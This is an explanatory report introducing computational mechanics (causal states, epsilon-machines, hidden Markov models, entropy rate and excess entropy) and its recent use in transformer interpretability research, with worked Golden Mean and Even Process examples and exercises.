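# Learning computational mechanics for interpretability and alignment research

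## What computational mechanics is and why alignment researchers study it

Computational mechanics is a theory of prediction developed within physics. It describes what an observer must remember of the past to predict the future as well as possible. The past can be any sequence of observations with some randomness in it, such as the measured speeds of a turbulent fluid or the letters of a text. The theory represents what the observer must remember as an abstract machine whose states hold only the information needed for prediction. Since 2024, some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have used the theory to predict what they should find inside a neural network.

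A café stamps a customer's card for each of five drinks and gives the sixth free. One regular tosses a coin each time to choose between coffee and tea. Her old receipts help predict her next ones only by showing how many stamps are on her card, from zero to five. The order of her past coffees and teas doesn't help, because each coin toss is independent. If another customer also chooses by coin toss and has the same number of stamps, the same predictions apply to both, however different their receipts, so a forecaster loses nothing by treating their histories as equivalent.

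The physicist James Crutchfield has made this a general rule: do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future (Crutchfield 2017, *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*). The rule sorts every possible pile of café receipts into six classes. It sorts every record of a bare coin's tosses into one class, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. Coin tosses are as unpredictable as a sequence gets, but predicting them takes no memory, because the best forecast of a completely random sequence is a guess (Grassberger 2017, *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that*). So a process's unpredictability is a separate quantity from how much an observer must remember to predict it.

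Suppose a new barista knows the stamp scheme but has never seen the customer's card. Before the first receipt, any of the six counts is possible. A paid drink rules out an empty card, and a free drink or five paid drinks in a row reveals the exact count. Until then, the barista has to assign a probability to each possible count and update the probabilities after every receipt. This is harder than knowing how the scheme works. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Riechers, a physicist who works on the theory, gives the example of a fox that could act like a mouse but would still go hungry, because it has to predict the mouse.

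### From turbulence to causal states

Physicists came to the question through chaos. Since Laplace, they had believed that exact knowledge of the present and of the laws of motion would be enough to predict the whole future. Crutchfield (2011) recounts in *Between order and chaos* how deterministic chaos ended that confidence after two centuries. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until a forecast is worthless, even though the equations contain no randomness.

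Fluid turbulence became the test case in the 1970s. The leading conjecture was that a strange attractor drives turbulence. A strange attractor is an intricate shape in the space of all the fluid's possible states, and the fluid's motion settles onto it without ever repeating. Experimenters had only a list of velocities measured at one point in the flow. In 1980 and 1981, physicists including Crutchfield worked out how to reconstruct the attractor's geometry from such a list, and an experiment confirmed the conjecture in 1983.

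By 1987 Crutchfield had a method for extracting a system's equations of motion from data, but it worked well only when the researcher chose a family of equations that suited the system. When it failed, according to Crutchfield, the researcher had no clue from the failure where to look for a better family. To avoid having to guess the family, he borrowed from automata theory, the branch of computer science that classifies abstract machines by the kind of memory they need. In 1989 he and Karl Young published the result. They grouped a system's pasts by the futures they imply, called the groups causal states, and called the machine that moves among them an ε-machine (epsilon-machine).

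Cosma Shalizi, then a student in Crutchfield's group, wrote in the notebook page *Computational Mechanics* (1999), "The names are appalling, but I've not heard better ones." The word "causal" needs particular care. In *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), Shalizi notes that physicists use it more casually than statisticians do. An observer can use a causal state to predict what comes next, but can't use it alone to predict the effect of an intervention.

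For ten years, researchers had plausible arguments but no published proof of the central claims, that the ε-machine is the smallest machine that predicts as well as possible and that it is the only one of that size. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved both in *Computational Mechanics*, under fairly mild conditions on the process. No other summary of the past predicts better than the causal states. Any summary that predicts equally well stores at least as much information, and if it stores no more, it is equivalent to the causal states. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Statistical Physics* in 2001.

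The name "computational mechanics" contrasts the field with statistical mechanics, the part of physics that derives heat and pressure from the random motion of many particles. Statistical mechanics has good measures of disorder, but Shalizi and Crutchfield complained that it had no principled way to describe and measure structure. "Computational" refers to the theory of computation, and so to how a process stores information about its past and uses it to produce its future. In an unrelated branch of engineering with the same name, "computational" refers to computer simulation.

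Grassberger disputes the 1989 starting date. He argues that his 1986 paper already contained the machines, their states and the measure of memory, under different names, and that he explained them to Crutchfield at a workshop in 1987. Crutchfield wrote his history partly as a reply to such criticisms, which he calls misguided. Shalizi, though a former student of Crutchfield, credits Grassberger in his survey *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* with the idea of measuring complexity by the information that optimal prediction requires, but adds that Grassberger gave no procedure for finding the best predictors. Grassberger replies that he left out the details because the procedure was such a direct extension of a standard automata algorithm. So Grassberger has a strong claim to the complexity measure, and Crutchfield and Young have one to the explicit construction that people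 now learn.

Shalizi counts at least six independent inventions of the basic scheme of computational mechanics. The earliest was by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, and the most mathematically complete was by the probabilist Frank Knight in 1975. Two later ones come from machine learning. They are Herbert Jaeger's observable operator models, which Shalizi dates to 1999, and the predictive state representations of Littman, Sutton and Singh, which he dates to 2002. Readers who know either of these already know part of computational mechanics.

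### Tokens, transformers and probes

A language model is a predictor, so a theory of prediction is relevant to it. Developers cut text into tokens, often words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. (In a toy experiment, the vocabulary may be three letters.) The model receives a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each item in the vocabulary as the next one. In next-token training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The training procedure doesn't specify what the model should learn about the world.

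In the AXRP interview, Riechers uses a corollary of the Shalizi and Crutchfield theorems to argue that predicting the next token as well as possible implies predicting the entire future as well as possible. In the café, the next drink is a paid one whether a card has three stamps or four, so a forecaster who cared only about the next receipt might treat the two cards as the same. After that drink, the four-stamp card has earned a free drink and the three-stamp card has not, but the forecaster can't tell them apart. To get every next forecast right, a forecaster has to keep distinctions that make no difference yet. The corollary is about perfect predictors, so for real networks, which are imperfect, it is a hypothesis to test.

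Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. These running totals, one vector for each position in the text, are called the residual stream. A typical layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and it is the only part that can do so. A small network called a multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

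Adam Shai, a neuroscientist interviewed alongside Riechers on AXRP, illustrates this with preliminary experiments on a transformer whose vocabulary was only A, B and C. Plotted on a suitable plane, the residual stream begins as three points, one per letter. The first attention step produces a filled-in triangle. Adding that triangle to the three points gives three triangles arranged in a triangle, which the multilayer perceptron then stretches. Each further layer adds finer structure.

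Researchers need access to the weights to see any of this. *Three Ideas and a Black Box* (Henry, 2026) compares the work to testing a radio by taking readings from its wiring, whereas an outsider can only listen to the sound. The researcher runs text through the model and records its activations, the numbers that appear inside it at each layer. Henry uses one of the simplest methods. He writes pairs of passages, one with a concept such as sarcasm and one without it, then subtracts the average activation of the passages without the concept from the average of those with it. The difference is a direction, and how far a new passage's activations lie along it measures how much of the concept is present.

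A linear probe generalises this. The researcher collects many activations, along with the true value of some quantity for each, and fits a linear regression that predicts the quantity from the activations. If the regression also works on activations it wasn't fitted to, the network carries the quantity in a form that a weighted sum can recover. In computational mechanics the quantity is usually a list of probabilities, like the barista's beliefs about the card. A successful probe shows that an outsider can read the quantity off the activations, but it doesn't show whether the network's later layers use it.

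### How the theory reached AI safety

Shai came across computational mechanics years before he had a use for it. He was training rats and recording from their visual cortex, and he says in the AXRP interview that he annoyed his lab mates with a theory he could not apply. Around 2022, he discussed it with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, at an event. Riechers had earned his doctorate in Crutchfield's group and considered neural networks unprincipled. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to him unexpectedly to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded crazy but heard him out.

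Shai and Riechers had the same reasonable objection. Computational mechanics describes systems that evolve in time, whereas a transformer is feedforward, so information passes through its layers once without looping back. Riechers changed his mind when he came to think that the relevant time runs along the text. At each new token, the network has a little more context, and its internal state at that position can serve as an observer's updated belief. Shai then contacted Sarah Marzen, a physicist who had worked on prediction with limited memory, and the four began looking for a test.

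*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on small transformers trained on sequences from simple machines of known design. A linear probe could recover from the residual stream the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the machine's hidden states. For one machine, those probabilities form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and the probe recovered the fractal too.

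By then Riechers had joined MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, and given up a path to a tenured post in Spain. Shai was affiliated with PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into the field. In 2024 the two founded Simplex, a research organisation, to build on the result. It now also mentors others. Astera's *AI safety* page calls Simplex the foundation's largest effort towards a scientific understanding of intelligence. The wider area is still small. Shallow Review's *Representation structure and geometry*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that it has the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers, and lists Simplex first.

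Computational mechanics appeals to alignment researchers partly because it lets them work out the expected structure from the data alone, then check whether a network has it. Much interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, instead begins by exploring a trained model. In *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), Shai complains that the field often does not know exactly what it is looking for. Knowing the expected structure could also help researchers evaluate other tools. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, split activations into simpler "features". Nobody has a list of the correct features of a real language model to check these against, but a toy process provides something close to one. And because the mathematics describes the data and the best possible predictor, it still applies when developers change the architecture.

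Riechers and Shai acknowledge in the AXRP interview that the route from there to safer AI is long. They hope that better understanding will lead to better tests of what models can do and better decisions about building them. The smallest machine that could generate the text of the internet would be far too large for any residual stream to represent in full, so a real model must compress it. When they spoke, they had no theory of how models do this, and they could not explain why the beliefs appear in linear form. The theory also mostly describes an observer that predicts, while much of the worry about AI concerns systems that act. Its extension to systems with both inputs and outputs was at an early stage. The case for studying computational mechanics is that it makes exact predictions that hold in small networks. Whether those predictions can be extended to large networks is uncertain, and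 I think it would be hard to judge the prospects well without first learning the small cases.

Newcomers can work through those small cases. Once they have learned the basics, they should be able to compute by hand the causal states of a process with two or three hidden states, along with an observer's belief states. They should also be able to understand where each predicted shape in the current papers comes from, then train a small transformer on a process they choose and fit a probe to it. The mathematics is mostly conditional probability and multiplying small matrices, and the rule for updating a belief after a new token takes one line in the paper by Shai and colleagues.

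## Stochastic processes, Markov chains and hidden Markov models

To work through the small cases, a reader needs two rules of probability and a little matrix algebra. The first rule is that the probability of a and b together is the probability of a times the probability of b given a. The second is that summing a joint probability over every value of one quantity gives the probability of the other. The matrix algebra is mostly multiplying a row of numbers by a small matrix, though one step uses an eigenvector.

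Papers in the field also use measure theory, continuous time and ergodic theorems, but newcomers can leave all of these for later. Measure theory defines probabilities over infinite sequences, where any one sequence usually has probability zero. The ordinary probabilities of finite sequences are enough to start with. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, refer readers to textbooks by Billingsley and Gray for the measure theory. Continuous time matters for many physical systems, but tokens arrive one by one. Riechers and Crutchfield (2017), in *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I*, treat it as a separate extension in which rates replace transition probabilities. Ergodic theorems connect probabilities with long-run frequencies, and a beginner can take the one result that matters on trust.

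### Processes and their words

A stochastic process is a probability distribution over sequences of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1. The sequences here are infinite in both directions, so in practice one describes a process by the probability P(w) of each word w, which is a finite run of symbols such as 0110. These probabilities must be consistent with each other. Some symbol must follow every 01, so P(010) + P(011) = P(01), and some symbol must come before it, so P(001) + P(101) = P(01).

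A process is stationary if the probability of each word is the same at every position in the sequence. In the café example from the previous section, if 0 stands for a paid drink and 1 for a free one, every sixth symbol is a 1. If the card is equally likely to hold any of its six possible stamp counts when the record begins, then a 1 has probability 1/6 at every position, and the process is stationary. If the record always begins with a new card, the first drink is always paid for and the sixth is always free, so the process is not stationary. Travers and Crutchfield (2011) point out in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* that the word probabilities completely determine a stationary process. Two machines that give every word the same probability therefore generate the same process, even if their internal structures differ.

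A stationary process is ergodic if one long sequence is enough to estimate all its word probabilities, because each word appears in it about as often as its probability implies. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, observe that this helps a researcher who can't restart the system at will. Not every stationary process is ergodic. Suppose one fair coin toss chooses between a machine that prints only 0s and a machine that prints only 1s. Each word has the same probability at every position, so the process is stationary, and the probability of 000 is 1/2. But in any one sequence 000 appears either at every position or at none, so that probability can't be estimated from a single sequence, however long.

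The Markov order of a process is the smallest number R such that the last R symbols predict the next symbol as well as the whole past does. A sequence of coin flips has order 0. The café's record of paid and free drinks has order 5, because the next drink is free exactly when the last five were all paid. The last four drinks aren't enough, because either kind can follow four paid drinks in a row. In *Inferring Markov Chains*, Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler describe a process of order k by a table that gives the probability of each next symbol after each word of length k. With two symbols there are 2^k such words, so each extra symbol of memory doubles the size of the table. Some quite simple processes have infinite Markov order, so no finite table of this kind can fully describe them.

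### Markov chains and the stationary distribution

A Markov chain moves at random among a set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Its transition matrix T holds these probabilities, with a row for each state the chain might leave and a column for each state it might enter. This chain has two states:

```
               to A   to B
T  =  from A    1/2    1/2
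      from B     1      0
```

From A, the chain stays or goes to B with equal probability. From B, it always returns to A. Each row adds up to 1 because it contains the probabilities of all possible next states.

An observer who isn't sure of the state can write down a row of probabilities p = (probability of A, probability of B). One step later, the probabilities are pT. If the observer starts out certain of A, the probabilities run (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (3/4, 1/4), (5/8, 3/8) and converge to (2/3, 1/3), which another step leaves unchanged.

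A distribution that a step leaves alone is a stationary distribution, and its symbol is π. It satisfies

**π = πT**

The first column of this chain's transition matrix gives the probability of A after a step, which is half the old probability of A plus all of the old probability of B. The stationary distribution stays the same after a step, so π_A = ½π_A + π_B. A is therefore twice as likely as B, and since the two probabilities add up to 1, π = (2/3, 1/3).

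π is a left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. "Left" means that the vector is a row placed to the left of the matrix. T also has a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, the column of ones, which the papers write as a bold **1**. The equation T**1** = **1** means that every row of T adds up to 1.

The distinction between left and right eigenvectors causes trouble in practice. Many software routines, including NumPy's standard one, return right eigenvectors, so a programmer who wants π has to transpose T first. Some courses also use the transpose of T as their transition matrix. Fei, Livezey and Pitkow use the same row convention as here in *Tutorial 2*, a hands-on lesson from the online school Neuromatch Academy, and they warn students that another lesson in the same course uses the transpose.

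If every state can reach every other state, π is unique, but the chain may not converge to it. The stamp card steps through its six counts in a fixed cycle, so an observer who knows the count today will still know it after a thousand drinks. That observer's distribution never converges to the stationary one, which gives each count probability 1/6. It's therefore safer to find π by solving π = πT than by computing high powers of T.

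### Two processes from one chain

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a Markov chain that moves among states the observer can't see and emits a visible symbol at each move. It is specified by a labelled transition matrix T(x) for each symbol x. The entry in row i and column j of T(x) is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. Row i of T(x) adds up to the probability that state i emits x, which is usually less than 1. Adding the labelled matrices over all the symbols gives the ordinary transition matrix T.

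Two ways of labeling the two-state chain above are standard examples throughout computational mechanics. Crutchfield (2001), in *Practical Computational Mechanics*, set both as exercises for a group at the Santa Fe Institute.

In the **Golden Mean Process**, state A either emits 1 and stays in A or emits 0 and goes to B, each with probability 1/2. State B always emits 1 and returns to A.

```
T(0) =   0   1/2        T(1) =  1/2   0
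         0    0                  1    0
```

After a 0 the machine is in B, where it can only emit a 1, so two 0s never occur in a row. Any sequence without a double 0 is possible. The name comes from the number of possible words of each length. There are 2 words of length one, 3 of length two, 5 of length three and 8 of length four. These are Fibonacci numbers, and the ratio of each to the one before tends to the golden mean, about 1.618.

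In the **Even Process**, state A emits 0 and stays, or emits 1 and goes to B, each with probability 1/2. State B emits 1 and returns to A.

```
T(0) =  1/2   0         T(1) =   0   1/2
         0    0                  1    0
```

Here, every 1 that takes the machine out of state A is paired with a 1 that brings it back, so the 1s between any two 0s come in blocks of even length.

T(0) + T(1) gives the same T for both processes, so their hidden states move in the same way and both have π = (2/3, 1/3). The processes differ only in the labels on the moves.

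### The probability of a word

Suppose the machine starts in state i, emits x1 as it moves to j, and then emits x2 as it moves to k. The probability of this path is the starting probability π_i, times the (i, j) entry of T(x1), times the (j, k) entry of T(x2). The observer sees only the word x1x2, so the probability of the word is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that could have produced it.

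In the Even Process, the word 11 has two such paths. The machine can go from A to B and back to A, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3, or from B to A and back to B, with probability 1/3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/6. The word therefore has probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

Matrix multiplication does this adding up automatically. Multiplying π by T(x1) adds up over the starting state i, and multiplying the result by T(x2) adds up over the middle state j. A final multiplication by the column of ones adds up over the last state k. The same reasoning works for a word of any length:

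**P(x1 x2 … xn) = π T(x1) T(x2) … T(xn) 1**

The matrices stand in the order in which the symbols appear. Swapping them usually changes the answer.

The easiest way to calculate a word's probability by hand is to multiply from left to right, keeping only a row of numbers. For the word 0110 in the Even Process, the row starts as (2/3, 1/3). Multiplying by T(0) gives (1/3, 0), then T(1) gives (0, 1/6), T(1) again gives (1/6, 0), and T(0) gives (1/12, 0). The entries in this last row add up to 1/12, the probability of the word. For 010, the row becomes (0, 0) at the last step, because the machine must be in B after 01 and B can't emit a 0.

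| Word | Golden Mean Process | Even Process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 00 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 11 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0110 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 01110 | 1/24 | 0 |

Someone who counted only single symbols could not tell the processes apart. Pairs separate them at once.

The formula also shows why the machine should start from π. The probability of a word one place later is the sum, over every possible symbol, of the probability of that symbol followed by the word. This sum inserts T just after π, and since πT = π, the probability stays the same. The word therefore has the same probability at every position, so the process is stationary. Travers and Crutchfield show that the process is also ergodic if every state can reach every other. This is the only result the reader needs to take on trust.

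An observer who knows something about the current state can replace π with another distribution, and the formula then gives the probability of what comes next. The section on belief states uses the formula this way.

### Why the Even Process has no finite order

In the Golden Mean Process, every transition that emits a 1 ends in state A, and every transition that emits a 0 ends in state B. The last symbol therefore determines the current state, which sets the probabilities for the next symbol. After a 0, the next symbol is always a 1, and after a 1, it is a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The process has Markov order 1 because these probabilities depend on the last symbol and, once it is known, earlier symbols don't change them.

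In the Even Process, the machine is always in A after a 0, but it could be in either state after a 1. To know which, an observer must count the 1s since the last 0. If the count is even, the machine is in A and the next symbol is a 0 with probability 1/2, and if the count is odd, the machine is in B and the next symbol cannot be a 0.

If the process had some finite order R, any two pasts with the same last R symbols would give the same forecast. But one past can end in a 0 followed by R 1s, and another in a 0 followed by R + 1 of them. Both have positive probability, and both end in R 1s. One has an even number of 1s after its last 0 and the other has an odd number, so their forecasts differ. This holds for every R, so the process has no finite order.

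No Markov chain of finite order reproduces this process exactly, but a long one comes close. An observer who sees only the last ten symbols loses track of the state only when all ten are 1s, which happens one time in 32. A table of order 10 would therefore be nearly right, but it would have 1,024 rows and still sometimes be wrong. The hidden Markov model is exact with only two states, which is the main reason to use hidden states.

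The argument does not depend on the value 1/2. The counting problem would be the same if A emitted 0 with probability 0.9. *The Many Roads to Synchrony* (James, Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) generalizes this by showing that when a process is represented by its ε-machine, its Markov order depends on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities. The paper also reports an exhaustive survey in which infinite Markov order dominates among processes with finite memory, so the Even Process is the more typical of the two examples.

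### The forward algorithm and the textbook HMM

Readers from machine learning may already know the left-to-right calculation as the forward algorithm, which avoids listing paths. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (June 2026) uses sequences of ten symbols from a three-state machine in its experiments. A word of length ten passes through eleven states, so there are up to 3^11 = 177,147 paths to add up. Multiplying a row of three numbers by ten 3×3 matrices takes only 90 multiplications. In general, the number of multiplications is proportional to the length of the word times the square of the number of states.

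Over a long sequence, the numbers in the row shrink until a computer rounds them to zero. Dividing the row by its total after every symbol prevents this. *Hidden Markov Models*, a chapter of lecture notes from a Stanford statistics course, explains that each total is the probability of the latest symbol given all the earlier ones. Multiplying the totals gives the probability of the whole word. The totals are also the next-token probabilities that an ideal language model would assign to these symbols.

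In that chapter's model, as in most machine-learning textbooks, the states emit the symbols, whereas here the transitions do. The model has one matrix of transition probabilities and a separate table of emission probabilities for each state. The chapter's example is a casino that switches between a fair die and a loaded one that shows a six half the time. After each roll, the casino swaps the fair die for the loaded one with probability 0.05, and swaps back with probability 0.1.

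We can write such a model as labelled matrices. If state i emits x and then moves, the (i, j) entry of T(x) is the probability that i emits x times the probability that i moves to j. For the casino, the entry of T(six) for the move from the fair die to the loaded one is 1/6 × 0.05. Every state-emitting model is therefore a special case of a transition-emitting one, in which the symbol and the next state are independent given the current state.

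A transition-emitting model can also be converted into a state-emitting one by making each labelled transition a state, but the result may need more states. In the Even Process, a machine in state A stays there if it emits a 0 and leaves if it emits a 1, so the symbol determines the move. A state-emitting model of this process needs three states instead of two. Researchers in computational mechanics prefer transition-emitting models because ε-machines have that form. Travers and Crutchfield mention that state-emitting models are simpler and more common, and that other authors call them Moore models and the transition-emitting kind Mealy models.

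Current interpretability papers use both conventions, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses labelled matrices, with the same π = πT and the same column of ones. It then allows entries that aren't probabilities, which gives the generalised hidden Markov models (GHMMs) that later sections mention. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses separate transition and emission matrices, and addresses a timing detail that is easy to get wrong. The state at time t emits token t, but a transformer has received only the earlier tokens when it predicts that one. A researcher should therefore compare its activations with a belief about the state at time t that uses only those earlier tokens. Many textbook routines instead return a belief that already includes token t. Labelled matrices make this mistake harder to make, because the row after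 n symbols always describes the state that will emit symbol n + 1.

Definitions of the example processes vary between papers. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) defines the Golden Mean Process as this report does, forbidding two 0s in a row. *The Elusive Present* (2015) swaps the symbols and forbids two 1s in a row. Crutchfield and Jurgens give the Golden Mean and Even Processes matrices with three and four rows, respectively, because they include extra states for an observer who has just started watching. They also give two lists of the Even Process's forbidden words, which disagree. The correct list contains words with an odd number of 1s between two 0s.

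### Exercises

A reader who can do most of these without looking back is ready to go on.

1. A chain moves from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with probability 0.6. Find π. (Answer: (3/4, 1/4).)
2. Find the probability of 1101 in the Golden Mean Process and in the Even Process. (1/6 and 1/12.)
3. Start the Golden Mean machine in A for certain, instead of from π. How likely is a 0 as the first, second and third symbol, and is the resulting process stationary? (1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, so it isn't.)
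4. A sequence repeats 001 for ever, and all three starting points are equally likely. What is its Markov order? (2, because a single 0 could come before either symbol.)
5. An observer of the Even Process starts from π and sees only 1s. How likely is a 0 after one of them, after two and after three? (1/4, 1/3 and 1/4.)
6. Find π for the casino, then the probability of two sixes in a row. (π is (2/3, 1/3) again, and the probability is about 0.098. Independent rolls with the same share of sixes would give 0.077.)
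7. Write a program that generates 100,000 symbols from the Even Process and counts its words. (About half of all pairs should be 11, and 010 should never appear.)

Exercise 5 is the best test because it combines the word formula with conditional probability and previews much of the section on belief states. For gaps in the material on HMMs, *Hidden Markov Models* is short and comes with code, though readers will have to translate its conventions. For Markov chains, the usual reference is *Elements of Information Theory* by Cover and Thomas, a course text for Crutchfield's *Physics of Information*. Chapter 4 of Cover and Thomas covers Markov chains and their entropy rates, the next topic in this report.

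## Entropy, entropy rate and mutual information

A process's word probabilities describe it completely, but it is hard to tell from a list of them how unpredictable the process is or how much its past helps predict its future. Information theory measures each with a number. Claude Shannon founded the field in the 1940s to study communication, and computational mechanics requires only a small part of it.

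### Uncertainty in bits

An outcome of probability p has a surprise of −log2 p, in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, an outcome of probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy is the average surprise:

**H[X] = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x)**

Feldman (1998), in *A Brief Introduction to Information Theory, Excess Entropy and Computational Mechanics*, connects entropy to a guessing game. Suppose X takes four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A player who asks yes-or-no questions about the values, from most to least likely, needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise. The average is 1.75 questions, which equals the entropy of X in bits. In general, the best strategy's average is at least the entropy and at most one question more.

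The entropy of n possible outcomes is highest when all are equally likely, when it equals log2 n bits. The café's stamp card, with six equally likely counts, has an entropy of log2 6, or 2.585 bits. In the Golden Mean Process, where two 0s never occur in a row, a symbol is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The entropy of a single symbol is therefore 1/3 × 1.585 + 2/3 × 0.585 = 0.918 bits.

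The conditional entropy H[X|Y] is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. In the Golden Mean Process, the symbol after a 0 is certain, and the symbol after a 1 is a fair coin toss, which has 1 bit of entropy. Since two-thirds of the symbols are 1s, the conditional entropy of the next symbol given the previous one is 2/3 of a bit.

On average, knowing one variable cannot increase our uncertainty about another. Feldman leaves out "on average", but a particular observation can increase uncertainty. For example, an observer who has just seen a 1 is more uncertain about the next symbol (1 bit) than one who has seen nothing (0.918 bits).

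The **chain rule** adds up uncertainty one variable at a time:

**H[X,Y] = H[X] + H[Y|X]**

For two neighbouring Golden Mean symbols, this gives 0.918 + 0.667 = 1.585 bits, which equals log2 3 because the three possible pairs are equally likely.

The **mutual information** of X and Y is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other:

**I[X;Y] = H[X] − H[X|Y]**

Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent. Neighbouring symbols of the Golden Mean Process have a mutual information of 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits.

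### The block entropy curve

The block entropy H(L) is the entropy of words of length L, with H(0) = 0. By the chain rule, the difference H(L) − H(L−1) is the uncertainty about a symbol for someone who has seen the L−1 symbols before it. Call this difference h(L). In a stationary process, extra context can't make the average forecast worse, so h(L) never rises as L grows. It can't fall below zero either, so it converges. Its limit is the **entropy rate**, which the papers write as h_μ:

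**h = lim [H(L) − H(L−1)]**

The ratio H(L)/L has the same limit, but it converges more slowly because it keeps averaging in the early symbols, which had little context.

At each length, h(L) − h is the part of the apparent randomness that more context would remove. The **excess entropy** E is the sum of these parts over all lengths. Since h(1), h(2) and so on up to h(L) add up to H(L), there are two ways to write it:

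**E = Σ [h(L) − h] = lim [H(L) − hL]**

For long words, H(L) is close to E + hL. A graph of H(L) against L starts at zero, rises most steeply at first and then approaches a straight line. The slope of that line is the entropy rate h, and its intercept on the vertical axis is the excess entropy E.

The excess entropy is also the mutual information between the past and the future. The mutual information between two neighbouring blocks of L symbols is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, or 2H(L) − H(2L). For long blocks, H(L) is close to E + hL, so the mutual information is close to 2(E + hL) − (E + 2hL), which equals E.

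For a fair coin, the curve is a straight line through the origin with slope 1, so the entropy rate is 1 bit and the excess entropy is zero. In the café's record of paid and free drinks, an observer who knows the position in the cycle can predict every later entry. The entropy rate is therefore zero, and the curve flattens at 2.585 bits, which is the excess entropy. Any sequence that repeats with period p has an excess entropy of log2 p, whatever the pattern within the period.

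The entropy rate and excess entropy of the Golden Mean Process can be calculated by hand. The next symbol depends on the past only through the last symbol, so h(2), h(3) and all later differences equal 2/3 of a bit, which is therefore the entropy rate. Only h(1) is larger, so the excess entropy is h(1) − h = 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits. This is again the mutual information between neighbouring symbols, because the last symbol contains all the information the past has about the future. More generally, for a process of Markov order R, the curve H(L) meets its linear asymptote at L = R, and E = H(R) − Rh.

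In the Even Process, 1s come in blocks of even length between 0s, and no finite amount of context is always enough. *Exact Complexity* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers, 2013) derives an exact formula for the process's h(L), which gives the right-hand columns. All values are in bits.

| L | Golden Mean H(L) | Golden Mean h(L) | Even H(L) | Even h(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
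| 2 | 1.585 | 0.667 | 1.792 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 2.252 | 0.667 | 2.585 | 0.792 |
| 4 | 2.918 | 0.667 | 3.355 | 0.770 |
| 5 | 3.585 | 0.667 | 4.085 | 0.730 |
| 6 | 4.252 | 0.667 | 4.804 | 0.719 |

Both processes have an entropy rate of 2/3, but h(L) for the Even Process is still well above that at length six, because an observer doesn't know the hidden state until a 0 appears. The probability of having seen only 1s halves with every two symbols, and h(L) − h halves with it. Someone who counted only pairs would put the entropy rate at 0.874 and mistake part of the structure for noise. The main theme of *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) is that regularities an observer misses look like randomness.

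Excess entropy has other names that are useful when searching the literature. Grassberger calls it "effective measure complexity", and other authors use "stored information" or "predictive information". The indexing of h(L) also varies. In some papers, L counts only the symbols already seen, so their h(L) is h(L+1) here.

### Training loss and the entropy rate

A language model's loss on a token is the surprise of that token, calculated from the probability the model assigned to it. Training code usually takes natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

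Suppose that after some past the true probabilities of the next symbol are P, and a model forecasts Q. The expected loss is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

**−Σ P(x) log2 Q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)**

**D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 [P(x) / Q(x)]**

The second part, D, is the **relative entropy**, which machine-learning papers usually call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative and is zero only when the forecast is exactly right. Swapping P and Q usually changes its value, so it isn't a true distance.

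Training cannot reduce the first part, because it depends only on the process. Its average over all possible pasts is the entropy rate. So the entropy rate is the lowest average loss any predictor can reach on a stationary process, and any loss a model has above that is an average relative entropy.

A predictor of the Golden Mean Process could ignore context and always give 0 a probability of 1/3. The relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to its forecast is then 0.585 bits after a 0 and 0.085 bits after a 1. Weighting these by 1/3 and 2/3, the probabilities of the two symbols, gives the excess loss from ignoring the past, 0.252 bits, which in this process equals the excess entropy. The total loss is 0.918 bits.

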